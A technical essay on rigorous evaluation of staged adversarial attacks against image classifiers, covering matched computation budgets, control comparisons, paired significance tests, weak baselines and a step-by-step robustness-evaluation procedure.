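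Every attack in the comparison should get the same amount of computation. Counting steps doesn't ensure this, because some attacks need extra passes through the model at each step, and others use them for restarts or for tuning their own settings. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks by counting forward and backward passes instead. Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps.

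The starting points and the number of restarts should also match, down to the same random noise for each image. The rule for keeping results matters too, because a staged attack that returns only its last point could lose a success after a switch, making its order look worse than it is. Many implementations return only the last point, so Cinà and colleagues wrapped each model in code that saved the best adversarial example from the whole run.

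Step size is harder to hold fixed. If the steps shrink over the run, the first loss gets the large steps and the second gets the small ones, so reversing the losses also changes the step sizes each one gets. A constant step size avoids this. Restarting the schedule at the switch also works, as long as the single-loss attacks restart theirs at the same step.

When the stages differ in length, a test of their order has to keep the number of steps on each loss the same. The reverse of 20 steps on loss A and then 80 on loss B is 80 on B and then 20 on A. Swapping only the names of the losses would give A four times as many steps as before, so a change in the result could come from the step counts instead of the order.

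### Which attacks to compare

Here is a design for two losses and 100 steps:

| Attack | Steps | What a comparison with "A, then B" tests |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50 and 50 | |
| B, then A | 50 and 50 | whether the order matters |
| Random order | 50 on each loss, shuffled | whether the attack needs long stretches on one loss |
| A alone | 100 | whether switching to B helps |
| B alone | 100 | whether starting with A helps |
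| Weighted sum of A and B | 100 | whether the losses must act at different times |
| Separate runs on A and B | 50 each, from the same start | whether B gains from starting where A ended |

If the staged attack beats both single losses but only ties with the reversed order and the separate runs, then using two losses helped but their order did not. The staged attack must beat the reversed one to support a claim about order, and it must beat the separate runs to support a claim that one stage helps the next.

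The two losses in the weighted sum may have very different scales, so an experimenter should try several weights and choose among them using images that aren't in the final test.

Five stages can be arranged in 120 orders, so a single reversal tests very little. The experimenter could instead run the planned order and 19 random ones. If order made no difference, the planned one would be the best of the 20 only 5% of the time.

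Antoniou and colleagues came closest to this design, running every comparison in the table except the random order. Most other studies of staged attacks include only one or two of these comparisons.

The whole comparison is worth repeating with more steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't make an attack more successful. It also points out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If a staged attack leads at 100 steps but ties at 1,000, it saves computation but doesn't change the final estimate of robustness.

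### How much could two separate runs explain?

Liu and colleagues published enough detail about one network to estimate how much of a staged attack's lead is available without staging. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 500 steps each of PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and their five-stage attack, SDM. PGD fooled the network on 56.55% of images and Carlini-Wagner on 56.28%, and 54.71% were common to both. On the 10,000 test images, that gives these counts:

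| | Carlini-Wagner succeeds | Carlini-Wagner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeds | 5,471 | 184 | 5,655 |
| PGD fails | 157 | 4,188 | 4,345 |
| Total | 5,628 | 4,372 | 10,000 |

An evaluator who runs both attacks and keeps every success breaks 5,471 + 184 + 157 = 5,812 images, or 58.12%. SDM broke 58.79%. A separate run on a second loss would therefore gain 1.57 points of SDM's 2.24-point lead over PGD, leaving 0.67 points.

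SDM's 0.67-point lead over the other two attacks combined is a net figure, so SDM broke at least 67 images that both others missed. The images that SDM broke and PGD missed make up 2.24% of the test set, which equals SDM's lead over PGD, so SDM apparently broke every image that PGD did. It may have missed some of the 157 images that Carlini-Wagner broke and PGD missed. On a ResNet-18, SDM missed 20 of 190 such images. At the same rate, it would miss about 17 of the 157 here and would have to break about 84 images that both other attacks missed to finish 67 ahead.

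The two separate runs also took 1,000 steps in total, twice as many as SDM. With 250 steps each, they would probably have fooled the classifier on slightly fewer images, which would increase SDM's unexplained lead.

Even so, the 67 images are not evidence about the effect of order, because SDM maximises losses that neither of the other attacks uses, and one of those losses alone might have made the classifier misclassify the same images. A proper control would be to run each of SDM's five losses separately for 100 steps from the clean image. Another would be to run the five stages in other orders.

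### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images of the same kind would give slightly different rates. For an attack that succeeds on 58% of images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or about half a percentage point. A 95% interval extends about one point in each direction. If two attacks ran on different sets of images, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.7 points, as large as many of the leads that staged attacks show.

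Attacks on the same images allow a much more precise comparison, because most images give the same result under both. Only the disagreements matter. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first attack breaks and $c$ the number that only the second breaks. If the attacks are equally strong, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and McNemar's test compares the difference with its expected spread:

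$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

For PGD and Carlini-Wagner, $b = 184$ and $c = 157$, so $z = 27/\sqrt{341} \approx 1.46$. Equally strong attacks would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, so PGD's lead of 0.27 points is weak evidence that it is stronger. The standard error of the difference is 0.18 points, about a quarter of what it would be if each attack had been tested on a separate set of images.

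SDM's net lead of 67 images over the two attacks combined is much more secure. In the least favourable case that fits the published figures, SDM missed all 157 images that only Carlini-Wagner broke, and it broke 224 that both other attacks missed. That still gives $z \approx 3.4$, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests.

### What can three images support?

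Some published differences are as small as 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000. One of them separates two staged attacks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*: Margin Decomposition and PMA, its counterpart for probabilities. The paper also gives the accuracy left when an evaluator runs both attacks, and from that we can work out how often they disagreed. These are three of its CIFAR-10 models:

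| Model | Broken only by PMA | Broken only by Margin Decomposition | PMA's lead | Chance of a gap this large if equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A4 | 11 | 8 | 3 images | 65% |
| Mixture of two classifiers | 33 | 17 | 16 images | 3% |
| WRN-106-16 | 17 | 2 | 15 images | 0.07% |

The three-image lead on WRN-A4 could easily be due to chance. The leads on the other two models are almost the same size, but the evidence is much stronger for WRN-106-16 because the attacks disagreed on only 19 images there, compared with 50 on the other model. A paper that reports only the two accuracies omits the number of images on which the attacks disagreed, which readers need to judge the difference.

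Three disagreements are too few to show that one attack is stronger. Even if all three favoured the same attack, two equally strong attacks would produce a split that one-sided 25% of the time. It takes at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to bring that chance below 5%, so on 10,000 images a lead under 0.06 percentage points cannot pass the usual test.

An experimenter can also estimate the necessary number of images in advance. If the attacks disagree on a share $D$ of images and the true difference is $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly

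$$n \approx \frac{8D}{\delta^2}$$

images. To confirm a 0.03-point difference between two attacks that disagree as often as they did on WRN-A4, an experimenter would need about 170,000 images. Finding a 0.3-point difference between attacks that disagree as often as PGD and Carlini-Wagner would take about 30,000.

These calculations treat the network as fixed and count only the variation between images. Random starting points add some variation, which an experimenter can measure by repeating the attack with different random seeds. A result on one network also may not hold for another, so a small lead is more convincing if it appears on every one of many networks. However, tests on the same images are not independent, so 29 wins on 29 networks are weaker evidence than 29 wins in independent experiments.

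### Weak baselines

Comparing a staged attack with a badly configured single-loss attack is a common way to overstate the benefit of staging. The baseline may use only cross-entropy, or a small fixed step size, as in the main comparison for Margin Decomposition.

Splitting a fixed number of steps among restarts can also weaken a baseline. Liu and colleagues compared attacks at different total numbers of steps, and gave Auto-PGD five restarts whenever the total was 100 or less. With ten steps in total, each Auto-PGD run had only two steps, too few to adjust its step size, while SDM used all ten in a single run. Liu and colleagues concluded that Auto-PGD performs poorly with 20 steps or fewer, but the restarts alone could produce that result.

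Cinà and colleagues found the same problem in a software library. They rated attacks by how small a change each one needed to fool the model. Let $\rho$ be the clean accuracy, $A$ the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget for the attack, and $A^*$ the same area when the best result from any tested attack counts for each image. The curve runs up to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the combined attacks leave no image correctly classified. The score is

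$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

so an attack scores 1 if it always finds the smallest known change. Under the $\ell_1$ norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 0.91 in its original code and about 0.26 in the ART library. ART used five random starts instead of one, which exhausted the allowed passes before the search reached smaller budgets.

On ImageNet under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Auto-PGD scored 0.39 in the original code and 0.97 in another library, AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10. A paper that reports only "Auto-PGD" as its baseline leaves out details, such as the loss and the implementation, that can affect the score more than staging does.

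None of the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench used a fixed step size, so fixed-step PGD is a poor substitute for the best single-loss attack. But the benchmark can't show whether the order of the losses matters, because it tests complete attacks with their default settings.

### Tuning and misleading rates

Tuning on the test images gives an attack an unfair advantage, because the best of several settings scores well partly by luck. Liu and colleagues chose SDM's stage lengths on two kinds of defence that also appear in their main results, while PGD kept a single step size. The bias is probably small for longer runs, where the choice of stages hardly mattered. It is safer to tune on other images or models and to try the same number of settings for each attack.

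Error rates under attack can also mislead when clean accuracy is low. One of Liu and colleagues' ImageNet targets, a CLIP model without adversarial training, misclassified 48.76% of images before any attack, so an attack that did nothing would have that same "success rate". These initial errors don't affect the percentage-point difference between two attacks, but Carlini and colleagues recommend always reporting clean accuracy.

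They also recommend counting an attack as successful on an image if any of the attacks fools the classifier on it, instead of reporting only the best attack's average. In the ResNet-34 example, this raises the error rate from 56.55% to 58.12% without a new attack.

### Published guidance

Carlini and colleagues' checklist dates from February 2019, and they planned to revise it as common mistakes changed. Several of its checks are useful for testing a staged attack. Evaluators should report every setting, try different step sizes, and use attacks that really differ. Anyone who proposes a new attack should also try it on defences that others have broken, to verify that it works at all.

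These checks still catch errors. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied them to the SABRE defence. In the original evaluation, SABRE's accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under a single gradient step, which should not happen with a working attack. The evaluation also included no gradient-free attack and no attack designed for SABRE.

Carlini and colleagues warn, however, that a completely ineffective defence could pass all of these checks. Pintor and co-workers instead developed indicators that an attack has failed, which *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes as passive. A triggered indicator is a reason to look for a better attack, but it doesn't establish that a staged attack would be the right one.

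In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show why no fixed sequence of losses can be enough. They examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks tailored to them, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. For five of the defences, their lessons included using a consistent loss, whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. For one of those five and four others, the lessons included choosing a better optimiser or better settings.

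Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They started with ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss and added complexity only when that failed. By this standard, a second stage is justified only if it beats a well-tuned single loss. They also conclude that attacks tailored to a defence cannot be automated, so a staged attack with preset losses can supplement tailored attacks but not replace them.

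### A procedure for evaluators

1. Measure clean accuracy, then run a standard test such as AutoAttack and save the result for each image.
2. Run PGD on a margin loss with steps that start large and shrink. Double the number of steps to check that it has converged.
3. Run one staged attack on the images that are still correctly classified. A 100-step run adds about 2% to AutoAttack's 4,900 steps.
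4. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.
5. If the staged attack breaks many new images, find out why, and design an attack for that particular defence.

The third step is most useful for defences that train with smoothed or mixed labels, because PGD has overestimated their robustness the most. It also helps when AutoAttack would take too long. In that case, the evaluator can pair the staged attack with targeted Auto-PGD, the combination that worked best in the million-scale evaluation.

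A single staged attack is usually enough. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models in the million-scale evaluation, adding Antoniou and colleagues' staged attack to PMA lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.08 points. On the tenth, the mixture of two classifiers, the drop was 0.47 points. Adding PGD on cross-entropy never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.03 points.

Ma and colleagues treat a substantial gap between PGD and their staged attack as a sign that a defence has imbalanced gradients. The gap proves that PGD overestimated the defence's robustness, but the cause could also be a small step size or a loss with its maximum in the wrong place. An evaluator can test for these other causes by running PGD with the staged attack's step sizes and then also replacing cross-entropy with the margin. If most of the gap remains after both changes, imbalanced gradients are a more likely explanation.

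A defence may still be useful when the gap is large, since the accuracy left after the strongest attack can be well above that of an undefended model. The same fault in the gradients can make both attacks fail, so a small gap does not prove robustness.
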